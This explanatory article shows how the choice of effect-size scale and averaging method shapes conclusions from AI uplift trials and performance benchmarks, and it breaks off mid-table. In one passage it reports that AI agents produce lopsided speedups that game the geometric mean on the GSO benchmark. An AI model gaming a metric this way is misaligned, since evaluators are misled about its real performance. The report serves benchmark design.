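# How the choice of effect-size scale shapes conclusions from AI uplift and capability evaluations

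## What are the ways to say how much AI changed a result?

To measure how much an AI system helps people, researchers usually compare work done with and without it. They might record how long a programmer takes to finish a task, or how many tumours a radiologist finds. An effect size is the number that expresses the change. It can be a difference, a percentage, a ratio or the logarithm of a ratio, and the same pair of results gives a different number on each scale. This matters because companies, regulators and newspapers tend to quote the effect size without the two results it came from.

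In AI policy, the usual word for how much AI changes a result is "uplift". In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) use "human uplift studies" for experiments that measure how access to AI changes human performance, but concede that the name is a misnomer because access does not always raise performance. Organisations also define the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors attempting harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The broad sense is the useful one for effect sizes. In this sense, uplift is the change, positive or negative, in what people achieve, or how fast they achieve it, when they have an AI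 system.

### A task that takes 60 minutes, or 40 with AI

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI (T₀) and 40 minutes with it (T₁). T₀ is the baseline, the result against which the change is measured.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | T₁ − T₀ | −20 minutes |
| Percentage change in time | 100 × (T₁ − T₀) / T₀ | −33.3% |
| Time ratio | T₁ / T₀ | 0.667 |
| Speed ratio | T₀ / T₁ | 1.5 |
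| Percentage change in speed | 100 × (T₀ / T₁ − 1) | +50% |
| Log-ratio of the times | ln(T₁ / T₀) | −0.405 |

Speed is work per unit of time. If a task that took 60 minutes now takes 40, someone who finished one an hour now finishes one and a half, so "33% less time" and "50% faster" both correctly describe the same 20-minute saving. The word "speedup" alone could mean either. Any ratio turns into a percentage change by subtracting 1 and multiplying by 100, so three times as much is an increase of 200%, not 300% as people often assume.

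The difference and the percentage can also rank results differently. *On Absolute and Relative Change* (Brauen, Erpf and Wasem, 2020) gives the example of a company where one sales channel grows from 500 units to 570 and another from 140 to 210. Both gain 70 units, but that is 14% for the larger channel and 50% for the smaller. Likewise, saving 20 minutes shortens a one-hour task by a third but a ten-hour task by only about 3%.

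The log-ratio is the natural logarithm (ln) of the ratio between two results, which is the power to which the constant e (about 2.718) must be raised to get that ratio. If nothing changes, the ratio is 1 and the log-ratio is 0. When AI cuts a task from 60 minutes to 40, the log-ratio is −0.405. Comparing speeds instead of times only flips its sign, to +0.405, but changes the percentage from −33.3% to +50%. Successive log-ratios also add up. If a better model later cuts the 40 minutes to 30, the two log-ratios, −0.405 and −0.288, sum to −0.693, which is the log-ratio for going from 60 minutes to 30. The percentages, −33.3% and −25%, sum to −58.3%, although the time has only halved. Brauen and colleagues recount earlier work showing that the log-ratio is the only measure of relative change that has both of these properties and also matches the ordinary percentage for small changes. Because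 log-ratios are small decimals, economists often multiply them by 100 and call the result log points, so the task that went from 60 minutes to 40 took 40.5 log points less time.

### Cancers that screening finds, and cancers it misses

Many outcomes are successes or failures rather than amounts of time, and these have their own measures. MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, is a good example because its raw counts are public. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups, 19 of whom were left out of the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

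Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance, so the control group's result can serve as the baseline. The baseline here is demanding, with two specialists per image. The trial measured the effect of a whole way of working, in which AI replaces some of the reading and assists with the rest, rather than the effect of adding AI to two radiologists. The AI group had 61,248 screen readings against 109,692 in the control group, or 44.2% fewer (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Other AI trials can have a vaguer baseline. Paskov and colleagues point out that AI tools are now part of so many people's ordinary work that it has become hard to specify a control group and keep AI out of it.

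Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Known cancers are those found at screening plus interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Screening found 338 of 420 known cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without, according to the medical news site ecancer. It therefore missed 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group.

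| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference, found | 80.5% − 73.8% | +6.7 percentage points | 0.7 to 12.6 |
| Risk ratio, found | (338/420) / (262/355) | 1.09, or 9% higher | 1.01 to 1.18 |
| Risk ratio, missed | (82/420) / (93/355) | 0.745, or 25.5% lower | 0.57 to 0.97 |
| Odds ratio, found | (338/82) / (262/93) | 1.46, or 46% higher odds | 1.04 to 2.05 |

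Statisticians call the probability of any outcome its "risk", even when the outcome is good. A difference between two percentages is measured in percentage points. Odds are successes per failure, here 4.1 cancers found for each one missed with AI and 2.8 without it. Odds and risk are nearly equal when an outcome is rare, but differ more as it becomes common. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, a manual for people who review medical trials, gives examples of both cases. Odds of 0.1 correspond to a risk of 0.091, while a risk of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19. Reading the 46% increase in odds as "46% more cancers found" would therefore be a serious mistake, and Higgins and colleagues report that published work commonly confuses odds ratios with risk ratios.

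The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and going from 90% to 99% adds 2.40.

If one counts missed cancers instead of found ones, the risk difference only changes sign and the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal, 0.68. The risk ratio, however, goes from 1.09 to 0.745, and neither of these two figures in the table can be calculated from the other without knowing the baseline. This is partly because the share of cancers found can't exceed 100%. Radiologists without AI already found 73.8% of known cancers, so even perfect screening could have raised that share by at most 35.5% in relative terms, whereas the share missed could have fallen by 100%.

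ecancer describes the rise in sensitivity as "a 9% increase", while Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces 29% more detected cancers. Both are correct relative increases, but in different quantities. The 9% is the rise in the share of known cancers that screening found. The 29% is the rise in cancers found per 1,000 women screened, 6.4 with AI against 5.0 without. The 29% is larger because the AI group had more known cancers in total, about 7.9 per 1,000 women against 6.7. That is a ratio of 1.18, and 1.09 × 1.18 is about 1.29. Random assignment should have left the two groups with about the same number of tumours, so some of the surplus probably consists of cancers that would not have come to light within two years without AI. Chance may account for the rest.

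The reduction in missed cancers also depends on the denominator. With AI, missed cancers were 25.5% lower as a share of known cancers, but only 12% lower per 1,000 women (1.55, against 1.76 without AI).

All of these figures are uncertain, since another 106,000 women would have produced somewhat different counts. If a study were repeated many times and a 95% confidence interval calculated each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The intervals in the table come from applying the usual large-sample formulas to the counts. "No effect" is 0 for a difference or a log-ratio and 1 for a ratio. All four intervals exclude the no-effect value, though some only narrowly.

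The 12% fall in interval cancers per woman is less certain. Gommers and colleagues give a ratio of 0.88 with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which ranges from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The result still passed the trial's main test, which was only whether AI support was no more than 20% worse.

### The estimand

Statisticians call what a study is trying to measure its estimand. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, defines an estimand as a precise description of the treatment effect that answers the trial's question. To specify one, researchers state which treatments they compare, in which population and on what outcome. They also state how they treat events that interfere, such as a patient abandoning the treatment, and which summary they use to compare the groups. *CRT-Estimands Framework* (Kahan, Bretz and colleagues, 2026)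 separates the estimand from the estimator, which is the statistical method, and from the estimate, which is the resulting number, such as an odds ratio of 1.25.

The choice between a risk ratio and an odds ratio is part of that summary, so it is part of the question rather than a later decision about presentation. The same is true of the choice of denominator. "The share of known cancers that screening finds" and "cancers found per 1,000 women" are different estimands, and the Swedish trial reported both. Kahan and colleagues also include weighting, because a trial across many hospitals can count every patient equally or every hospital equally. Researchers face a similar choice when they average results across many tasks.

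For AI trials, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template sentence with blanks for the population, the form of AI access, the effect size with its interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period. For MASAI, the sentence would read roughly: "Among women attending screening in southwest Sweden, assignment to AI-supported reading changed sensitivity by [effect size and interval], compared with double reading, with two years of follow-up." Either "6.7 points" or "9%" could fill the effect-size blank, so the writer still has to choose a scale and name it.

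### Scores without a true zero

Ratios make sense only if zero on the scale means none of the thing measured. Both examples qualify, because zero minutes means no time and zero cancers means no cancers. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on that scale is just the point at which water freezes.

Rubric scores, like temperatures in Celsius, often have an arbitrary zero, so the ratio of two scores depends on how the grades are numbered. Suppose graders mark laboratory plans from 1 to 5, and the average mark is 2 without AI and 4 with it. The score has doubled. If the same five grades are numbered from 0 to 4, the averages become 1 and 3, and the score has tripled, though the plans are the same. The difference is two grades either way. Percentage changes and log-ratios have the same problem as the ratio because they also depend on dividing one score by the other. Higgins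 and colleagues make a related point about scales that start high. On a scale from 20 to 30, the ratio of two averages must fall between 0.67 and 1.5, so it is not a suitable measure there, and combining it with ratios from a scale of 0 to 10 is unlikely to be reasonable.

Reporting a difference assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, though the scale doesn't need a true zero. If moving from grade 4 to grade 5 takes far more skill than moving from 1 to 2, an average gain of one grade is hard to interpret.

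Even a true zero causes problems when it is the baseline. If none of 20 people succeed without AI and 5 of 20 succeed with it, the difference is 25 percentage points, but calculating the risk ratio or the odds ratio would require dividing by zero. Higgins and colleagues describe the usual fix, which is to add one half to each of the four counts. Here that gives a risk ratio of 11 and an odds ratio of about 14.5, but the size of both ratios depends largely on the added half.

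### Converting between percentages, ratios and log points

Where ratios make sense, a percentage change p converts to a ratio r = 1 + p/100, and the ratio converts to 100 × ln(r) log points. A change of L log points converts back to a percentage change of 100 × (e^(L/100) − 1).

| Percentage change | Ratio | Log points |
|---|---|---|
| −90% | 0.10 | −230.3 |
| −50% | 0.50 | −69.3 |
| −10% | 0.90 | −10.5 |
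| −1% | 0.99 | −1.0 |
| +1% | 1.01 | +1.0 |
| +10% | 1.10 | +9.5 |
| +50% | 1.50 | +40.5 |
| +100% | 2.00 | +69.3 |
| +900% | 10.00 | +230.3 |

For small changes, the percentage and the log points are almost equal. The gap between them grows roughly with the square of the change. Brauen and colleagues show that it can't exceed the squared difference between the two results being compared, divided by the square of the smaller one. For a 5% rise that limit is a quarter of a log point, and the actual gap is about half that. In the Swedish trial, the 9% rise in sensitivity comes to 8.7 log points, so it hardly matters which one a reader sees, but the 44.2% fall in screen readings comes to 58 log points.

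## Why is "50% slower" not the reverse of "50% faster"?

Someone who works 50% faster, at 1.5 times the speed, finishes a 60-minute task in 40 minutes. If that person then slows down by 50%, to half the new speed, the task takes 80 minutes, not 60. The percentages also don't cancel if both refer to time, because 50% less than 60 minutes is 30, and 50% more than 30 is only 45. They cancel only if one refers to speed and the other to time. For example, 50% more speed reduces 60 minutes to 40, and 50% more time increases 40 to 60. Everyday English allows all of these readings, so "takes 50% more time" is safer than "50% slower". The word "speedup" needs the same care, including in the developer trials of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

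The mismatch arises because a percentage change divides by the starting value, and the return journey starts from a different value.

### One gap, two percentages

British men aged 20 are on average 177.3 cm tall, and women 163.6 cm. As Cole and Altman (2017) point out in *What is a percentage difference?*, women are therefore 7.7% shorter than men, while men are 8.4% taller than women. The percentages differ because the same 13.7 cm gap is divided by men's height in the first case and women's height in the second. The choice of divisor hardly matters when two numbers are close. At age 11, for example, girls are 0.523% taller than boys and boys are 0.520% shorter than girls. But the married couple with the largest recorded difference in height measured 188 cm and 94 cm, so he was 100% taller than her and she was 50% shorter than him.

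When a currency is devalued, a 25% rise in the value of foreign currencies is the same change as a 20% fall in the value of the domestic one. In *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, Törnqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980) write that having two figures for the same change caused many mistakes and quarrels in Finland, which had devalued its currency ten times since the Second World War.

Time and speed are related in the same way as the two currencies. If AI cuts the time for a task by a share p, speed rises by p / (1 − p), so 20% less time is 25% more speed and 50% less time is 100% more speed. Cole and Altman observe that one of the two numbers is often the obvious divisor, such as the earlier of two measurements. In an AI trial, the obvious divisor is the baseline without AI, but researchers can still report either time or speed, and the speed figure is always larger when AI helps. A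 comparison between two rival models may have no obvious baseline.

### Successive percentages do not add up

If a baby's weight rises by 10% one week and falls by 10% the next, the baby ends at 99% of the starting weight, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Two 10% rises in a row make a total rise of 21%, not 20%. Successive changes multiply, so adding the percentages is approximately right only when the changes are small.

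With AI, the successive changes often come from successive models. Suppose each new model cuts the time for a task by 20% from the previous model's time. After five new models, the task takes 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of its original time. Adding the five percentages would instead give a cut of 100%, which would mean the task took no time.

### Time can fall by 100% at most

The time a task takes can rise by 300%, but it can't fall by more than 100%. Doubling the time is a change of +100% and halving it is −50%, although each undoes the other. When the reduction is close to 100%, small differences in the percentage correspond to large differences in speed.

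| Reduction in time | A 60-minute task takes | Speed ratio | Log points (time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 minutes | 2 | −69 |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 5 | −161 |
| 90% | 6 minutes | 10 | −230 |
| 95% | 3 minutes | 20 | −300 |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 100 | −461 |

Going from 80% to 90% less time doubles the speed, though it looks like a modest improvement. Psychologists have found that people are bad at judging such savings.

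Whether the doubling in speed matters depends on what the user needs. Consider an employer who has a fixed set of tasks and pays by the hour. Cutting a task from 60 minutes to 12 saves 48 minutes, and cutting it again to 6 saves only 6 more. The second cut accounts for 11% of the total minutes saved but 30% of the total change in log points. The percentage of time saved is the better guide to this employer's labor costs, and its 100% limit reflects a real constraint, because no tool can save more time than the task took. Someone with fixed hours and an unlimited supply of tasks has more reason to look at speed, because the second cut would double the number of tasks they finish.

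### Why only the logarithm is both symmetric and additive

Törnqvist and the two Vartias proved that only the log-ratio avoids these problems. Their paper began as a Helsinki discussion paper and appeared in *The American Statistician* in 1985.

Let x be the old value and y the new one, both positive. The proof starts from a loose definition of an indicator of relative change, which must be zero when x and y are equal, positive when y is larger and negative when y is smaller. It must also increase continuously with y and not depend on the units, such as minutes or hours. Dividing both values by x is equivalent to changing the units, so the indicator can depend only on the ratio r = y/x and can be written H(r).

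Many formulas fit this definition. The ordinary relative change, r − 1, is one of them. Others divide the difference by the new value, by the larger of the two values or by their average. To choose among them, Törnqvist and colleagues add three conditions:

- The indicator is symmetric if swapping the two values only flips its sign: H(1/r) = −H(r).
- It is additive if the changes over two successive steps sum to the change over both: H(r × s) = H(r) + H(s).
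- It is normed if it matches the ordinary relative change when the change is tiny: H(r) / (r − 1) approaches 1 as r approaches 1.

Only the log-ratio, ln(r), satisfies all three. The argument relies mostly on additivity. Applying the same ratio n times must multiply the indicator by n, so H(rⁿ) = nH(r). The same rule holds for roots, and continuity extends it to every power. Any positive ratio r equals e raised to ln(r), so H(r) = ln(r) × H(e), which is the logarithm times a constant.

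Symmetry then follows, because the changes from x to y and back must sum to zero. The norming condition sets the constant to 1. Without it, other logarithmic units would also qualify, such as the decibel, on which doubling a sound's power adds about 3.

Brauen and colleagues give a different proof, which also shows what the log-ratio measures. They build the log-ratio by adding up tiny changes, each divided by the value at that moment. Suppose a task shrinks from 60 minutes to 40 one minute at a time. The relative falls are 1/60, then 1/59, down to 1/41, and they sum to 0.401. As the steps get smaller, the sum approaches 0.405, the absolute value of the log-ratio. The ordinary percentage change divides each minute by 60, so it comes to only 0.333.

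A simpler fix is to divide the difference by the average of the two numbers. For the married couple, this gives 66.7% in both directions. This measure is symmetric but not additive. A fall from 60 minutes to 40 is 40%, and a fall from 40 to 30 is 28.6%. These sum to 68.6%, but the fall from 60 to 30 is 66.7%. The log-ratio also equals the difference divided by an average, called the logarithmic mean. For 60 and 40 this mean is 49.3, and 20 minutes is 40.5% of 49.3 minutes. A log point is therefore one percent of the logarithmic mean, which a researcher would not otherwise measure.

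The theorem rests on conditions that can be questioned. Törnqvist and colleagues call asymmetry "obviously an annoying property", but it matters less in a trial with a control group, where everyone agrees on the baseline. The theorem also requires a measure that doesn't depend on units, which excludes the plain difference even though it is symmetric and additive (saving 20 minutes and then 10 more saves 30). Brauen and colleagues relaxed that requirement and found a family of symmetric and additive measures that includes both the plain difference and the log-ratio. The theorem therefore favours the logarithm only if one has already decided that relative change is what matters.

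The log-ratio also applies only to positive numbers. If AI removes a task entirely, the time falls by 100%, but the log-ratio is minus infinity. Studies with outcomes of zero need other methods.

### Sympercents

Researchers in several fields arrived at the same measure separately. *Mean relative error and standard relative deviation* (Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues, 2025) lists economics, medical statistics and psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception. Törnqvist and colleagues proposed calling it the "log-percentage" and hoped it would gradually replace the ordinary percentage. They converted Finland's trade figures as an example. Between 1978 and 1979, export prices rose by 12.3%, volume by 9.9% and total value by 23.4%. In log-percentages, the rises are 11.6, 9.4 and 21.0, and the first two sum to the third.

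*Sympercents* (Cole, 2000) calls the unit a "sympercent," short for "symmetric percentage difference." *Percentage differences, symmetry, and natural logarithms* (Cole and Altman, 2017) uses it to give the gap between men's and women's heights as 8.04% in both directions. The ordinary percentage difference is 7.7% relative to men's height and 8.4% relative to women's.

A sympercent, a log-percentage and a log point are all the same unit. When it is printed with an ordinary percent sign, readers can't tell from the number alone which kind of percentage it is. Cole and Altman, for example, use sympercents to compare upper-arm skinfold thickness between patients with two different bowel diseases, and report a difference of 30%, with a confidence interval from −11% to 71%. In ordinary percentages, the difference is 35%, with an interval from −10% to 103%. Large falls look even stranger, since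 a 90% cut in time is −230 sympercents. Chatfield and colleagues recommend remembering that doubling is +69 sympercents and halving is −69.

Cole defended the unit to the biostatistician Frank Harrell in the comments on Harrell's (2018) post about his dislike of percentages. Cole asked for the percentage difference between 3 and 4. The ordinary answer is 25% or 33%, depending on which number is the base, and Cole's is 29%. Harrell prefers plain ratios. These seem better for most readers because they need no new unit and still behave consistently. Reversing a comparison turns 2 into 1/2, and successive ratios multiply.

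Cole and Altman themselves admit that logarithms "can make non-statisticians uncomfortable". Some experimental evidence suggests that they also mislead. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, showed people the same COVID-19 deaths on a graph with either a logarithmic or an ordinary axis. According to the journal article, *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, people who saw the logarithmic version understood less accurately how the pandemic had developed, made worse predictions and preferred different policies. The experiment was about graphs, so it is only indirect evidence about log points in a sentence. But log points are unlikely to be easier to understand than logarithmic axes, because few people have come across log points, while the axes were in the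 news every day.

### An AI agent that halves the time or doubles the speed

One estimate from a recent AI trial can be correctly described in many ways. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can rerun the code behind a scientific paper and get the published result. The best agents now score close to 100%, so Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* whether an agent also helps people with this kind of work.

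They chose 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences and picked one published result from each. Five of the researchers then tried to reproduce these results in 50 sessions of up to three hours each. They used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the model GPT-5.4 in 25 sessions and worked without generative AI in the other 25. Who attempted which paper, and whether they used Codex, was assigned at random within limits that kept the design balanced. Everyone did five sessions of each kind, and every paper had at least one attempt of each kind.

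Nadgir and colleagues fitted a regression to the logarithm of each session's length, adjusting for the paper and the person. The estimated coefficient for working without the agent was 0.7485, and every figure in this table is calculated from it.

| Statement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time without the agent, compared with time with it | e^0.7485 | 2.11 times as long, or 111% more time |
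| Time with the agent, compared with time without it | e^−0.7485 | 0.47 times as long, or 53% less time |
| Speed with the agent, compared with speed without it | e^0.7485 | 2.11 times the speed, or 111% faster |
| Log-ratio of the times, ignoring its sign | 100 × 0.7485 | 75 log points |

Nadgir and colleagues describe their result in several of these forms, as a speedup "by about a factor of two", as completion time more than halving, and as manual sessions lasting 2.11 times as long. They say they think of uplift as a change in speed, so they estimated how much longer the work took without the agent instead of how much shorter it was with it. On the log scale, the opposite choice would only have changed the sign of the estimate, from 0.7485 to −0.7485.

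The standard error is 0.0919, which with so few participants gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8 times as long, or a time saving of about 38% to 64%. The true ratio may well be higher than 2.11, because five manual sessions reached the three-hour limit and the regression treats them as if they had finished then. None of the sessions with the agent reached the limit. However, the participants co-wrote the study and knew when they had the agent, which could have affected how hard they worked. Nadgir and colleagues also timed the sessions without verifying that the reproductions were correct. The evidence for a large time saving on these tasks is good, but a study of five people can't show how much other researchers would gain.

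### A coefficient of −0.5 means 39% less time

Readers can easily mistake the coefficient in such a regression for a percentage. Like any log-ratio, a coefficient c converts to a percentage change of 100 × (e^c − 1). A coefficient of 0.75 therefore means about 112% more time without the agent, or about 53% less time with it. Reading it as 75% less time with the agent would imply a speed ratio of 4, almost twice the actual estimate of about 2.1.

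| Coefficient on log time | Mistaken reading | Actual change in time | Actual change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −100% | −63% | +172% |
| −0.5 | −50% | −39% | +65% |
| −0.1 | −10% | −9.5% | +10.5% |
| +0.1 | +10% | +10.5% | −9.5% |
| +0.5 | +50% | +65% | −39% |
| +1.0 | +100% | +172% | −63% |

In a trial, the coefficient usually belongs to a dummy variable, which is 1 for work done with AI and 0 for work done without it. The economists Robert Halvorsen and Raymond Palmquist warned in 1980 against reading such coefficients as percentages. Giles (2011), in *Interpreting Dummy Variables in Semi-logarithmic Regression Models*, was surprised by how often researchers still overlooked the point, and the economist Marc Bellemare complains that he still has to review too many papers with the same mistake. The mistake is harmless for small coefficients, but at −0.5 it turns a time saving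 of 39% into one of 50%, and a speed ratio of 1.65 into 2.

Giles (2018), in *Interpreting dummy variable*, shows that the percentage also depends on which condition the researcher codes as 1. Changing the variable from 0 to 1 changes the outcome by e^c − 1, and changing it from 1 to 0 changes the outcome by e^−c − 1. The choice of coding can affect how strong the evidence looks. With the usual approximate formula for standard errors, the effect in the CORE-Bench study is 5.7 standard errors from zero when expressed as extra time without the agent, but 12.1 when expressed as time saved with it. The coefficient is 8.1 standard errors from zero in either direction, so it is the right number to test.

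Because e^c curves upwards, random errors in c make the estimated ratio slightly too high on average. The economist Peter Kennedy proposed correcting for this by subtracting half the squared standard error from c before converting it. For the CORE-Bench study, this lowers the ratio only from 2.11 to 2.10, but with a standard error of 0.5 it would lower the ratio by 12%.

Confidence intervals are a bigger problem in small studies. Giles simulated regressions with a true effect of +65% and built intervals in the usual way, extending about two standard errors either side of the estimated percentage. With ten observations, the average interval ran from −198% to +324%, although no positive quantity can fall by more than 100%. Calculating the interval for the coefficient first and then converting its ends to percentages rules out such impossible values.

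## How should speedups on different tasks be averaged?

Suppose that with AI a 1-hour task takes 2 hours and a 10-hour task takes 5. The time ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so on average a task takes 25% more time. The speed ratios are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so on average the work goes 25% faster. The log-ratios, +0.693 and −0.693, average zero, which means no change. Total hours fall 36%, from 11 to 7.

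These figures are all calculated correctly, but they differ because they weight the two tasks differently. Each one matches the change in total hours for some mix of short and long tasks.

| Average | Result | Mix with the same result in total hours | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 36% less time | 1 short, 1 long | 11 | 7 |
| Mean speed ratio | 25% more speed | 5 short, 2 long | 25 | 20 |
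| Geometric mean ratio | No change | 5 short, 1 long | 15 | 15 |
| Mean time ratio | 25% more time | 10 short, 1 long | 20 | 25 |

The ratio of means suits someone who has to complete exactly this list of tasks. It takes the list as fixed, although people who have AI may choose different tasks. The mean time ratio is the expected proportional change in time on a task picked at random, so it treats all tasks as if they took equally long without AI. The mean speed ratio treats them as if they took equally long with AI. It suits someone who spends one assisted hour on each kind of task and wants to know how many unaided hours the same work would have needed. For example, if AI halves speed on one task and doubles it on another, two assisted hours replace two and a half unaided hours. The geometric mean ratio describes the typical proportional change when a doubling and a halving count as equal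 and opposite.

### The three formulas

Write r for a task's time ratio, T₁/T₀, and suppose there are n tasks.

- Mean of ratios: (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n
- Geometric mean ratio: e raised to the power (ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln rₙ) / n
- Ratio of means: the sum of all the T₁ divided by the sum of all the T₀

The ratio of means is also an average of the r's, but it weights each task by its share of the total unaided time. It is lower than the mean of ratios when AI saves proportionally more time on long tasks, and higher when AI saves proportionally more on short ones.

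The mean of ratios is never below the geometric mean ratio, a case of Jensen's inequality. For any positive x, ln(x) is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. If r is a task's ratio and G is the geometric mean ratio, then ln(r/G) is at most r/G − 1 for every task. The average of ln(r/G) across tasks is zero by the definition of G, so the average of r/G − 1 can't be negative. The mean of the ratios is therefore at least G, and equals G only if AI changes every task by the same factor.

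The gap widens as the effects vary more. If the log-ratios are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the mean of the ratios is e^(s²/2) times their geometric mean, which makes it 5% larger when s is 0.3 and 65% larger when s is 1. The mean of speed ratios is also at least as large as their geometric mean, so averaging speed ratios never makes AI look worse than averaging time ratios does, and usually makes it look better.

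*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a population of tasks on which AI saves time according to some of the three averages and adds time according to others. The logarithms of the unaided times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. AI typically adds 10.5% to the time on a task of median length, but it does better on longer tasks. The log-ratio of aided to unaided time falls by 0.3 for each e-fold (about 2.7-fold) increase in unaided time. Individual tasks vary randomly around this trend with a standard deviation of 0.3.

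| Average | Calculation | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | e^(0.1 + 0.09) | +20.9% |
| Geometric mean ratio | e^0.1 | +10.5% |
| Ratio of means | e^(0.1 − 0.21) | −10.4% |

In this population, 59% of tasks take longer with AI. AI typically saves time only on tasks longer than about 1.4 times the median, which make up 37% of the tasks but 75% of the unaided hours. These numbers are invented, so they show that a reversal can happen, but not that it is common. Lijo recommends the ratio of means, arguing that a manager who talks of saving 30% of the hours is referring to total hours.

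### The dispute over computer benchmarks

Computer engineers argued about the same averages in the 1980s. To compare machines, they timed a set of programs on each one and combined the times into a single number, often after dividing each program's time by its time on a reference machine. The ordinary average of these normalised times depends on which machine is the reference. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to a computing textbook, has an example with two computers in which the one used as the reference comes out 5.05 times faster than the other.

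Fleming and Wallace, in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), advocated the geometric mean for normalised results because it gives the same comparison whichever machine is the reference. It is the only average that does this, assuming that the order of the numbers doesn't matter and that the average of x and x is x. For the reference to make no difference, the average of a set of products must equal the product of the averages. Any such average f of two numbers therefore satisfies f(x, y) × f(y, x) = f(xy, xy) = xy. Since f(x, y) and f(y, x) are equal, each is the square root of xy, which is the geometric mean.

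In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, Smith (1988) replied that the geometric mean was consistent but "consistently wrong". He assumed that the faster computer is the one that finishes the same work in less total time. He imagined three computers running two programs of 100 million arithmetic operations each.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
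| Program 2 | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Total time | 1,001 seconds | 110 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Ordinary mean speed (million operations per second) | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 1 is ten times as fast as Computer 3 by the ordinary mean of their speeds, although it takes 25 times as long to finish both programs. Computers 1 and 2 have the same geometric mean, although one takes nine times as long as the other. Only the harmonic mean agrees with total time. It is the number of speeds divided by the sum of their inverses, which equals total operations divided by total time when every program does the same amount of work. Smith's rule was to add up the times before normalising.

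Smith also took an example from Fleming and Wallace's own paper, with three processors and two programs that make up 60% and 40% of the work. Processor Y is the slowest by weighted average time (38, against 28 for X and 32 for Z) but the fastest by weighted geometric mean (23.0, against 26.4 for X and 30.3 for Z). Fleming and Wallace had used those figures to make much the same point, since their rules also recommended adding up raw times. They and Smith disagreed about what to do with results that have already been normalised.

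The geometric mean doesn't correspond to the time anyone will actually spend. Total time does, but only if the programs appear in the same proportions as in the user's real work. Smith's method therefore needs weights, and someone who doesn't know the workload can't choose the right ones. If a user of his three computers runs Program 1 a thousand times for every run of Program 2, the totals become 2,000, 10,100 and 20,020 seconds, and Computer 1 goes from slowest to fastest.

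### The same dispute in AI benchmarks

Several recent benchmarks test whether AI agents can make existing software run faster, and their designers have had to choose how to average the speedups. *GSO* (2025) uses the harmonic mean because an agent can exploit the geometric mean. If an agent makes one test 1,000 times faster and another 10 times slower, the geometric mean is a tenfold speedup. Yet if both tests originally took a minute, the total running time has risen from two minutes to just over ten. *GSO* reports that agents do produce such lopsided results.

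*SWE-fficiency* (2025), citing Smith, also uses the harmonic mean. Its score for each task is the agent's speedup divided by a human expert's speedup, and no task can score below 0.001. The harmonic mean has the opposite weakness, because very low scores dominate it. If an agent matched the expert on 497 tasks and scored 0.001 on one more, its average would be 0.33 instead of 1.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* that the worst ten of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in an agent's score. When they limited the penalty for a bad task, six of eight agents changed rank. The official rankings of GSO and SWE-fficiency disagree on 9 of the 28 pairs of those agents, but averaging explains only part of the disagreement because the two benchmarks also contain different tasks.

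Fleming and Wallace's argument is stronger when there is no natural baseline. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compares how fast software runs after different models have repaired it. No model is the obvious reference for the others, so the study uses the geometric mean, which leads to the same conclusion whichever model is in the denominator. Related studies that use the harmonic mean usually have a fixed expert solution as a baseline, like the control group in a trial.

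The choice of average can also change which model ranks first. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 agents 32 scientific programs to speed up. Its main score is the average share of running time saved, which is 1 minus the mean ratio of new to old running time. Programs that fail or run slower count as saving nothing. The paper also reports the geometric mean of the speed ratios.

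| Model | Average running time saved | Geometric mean speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.83 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 3.94 |

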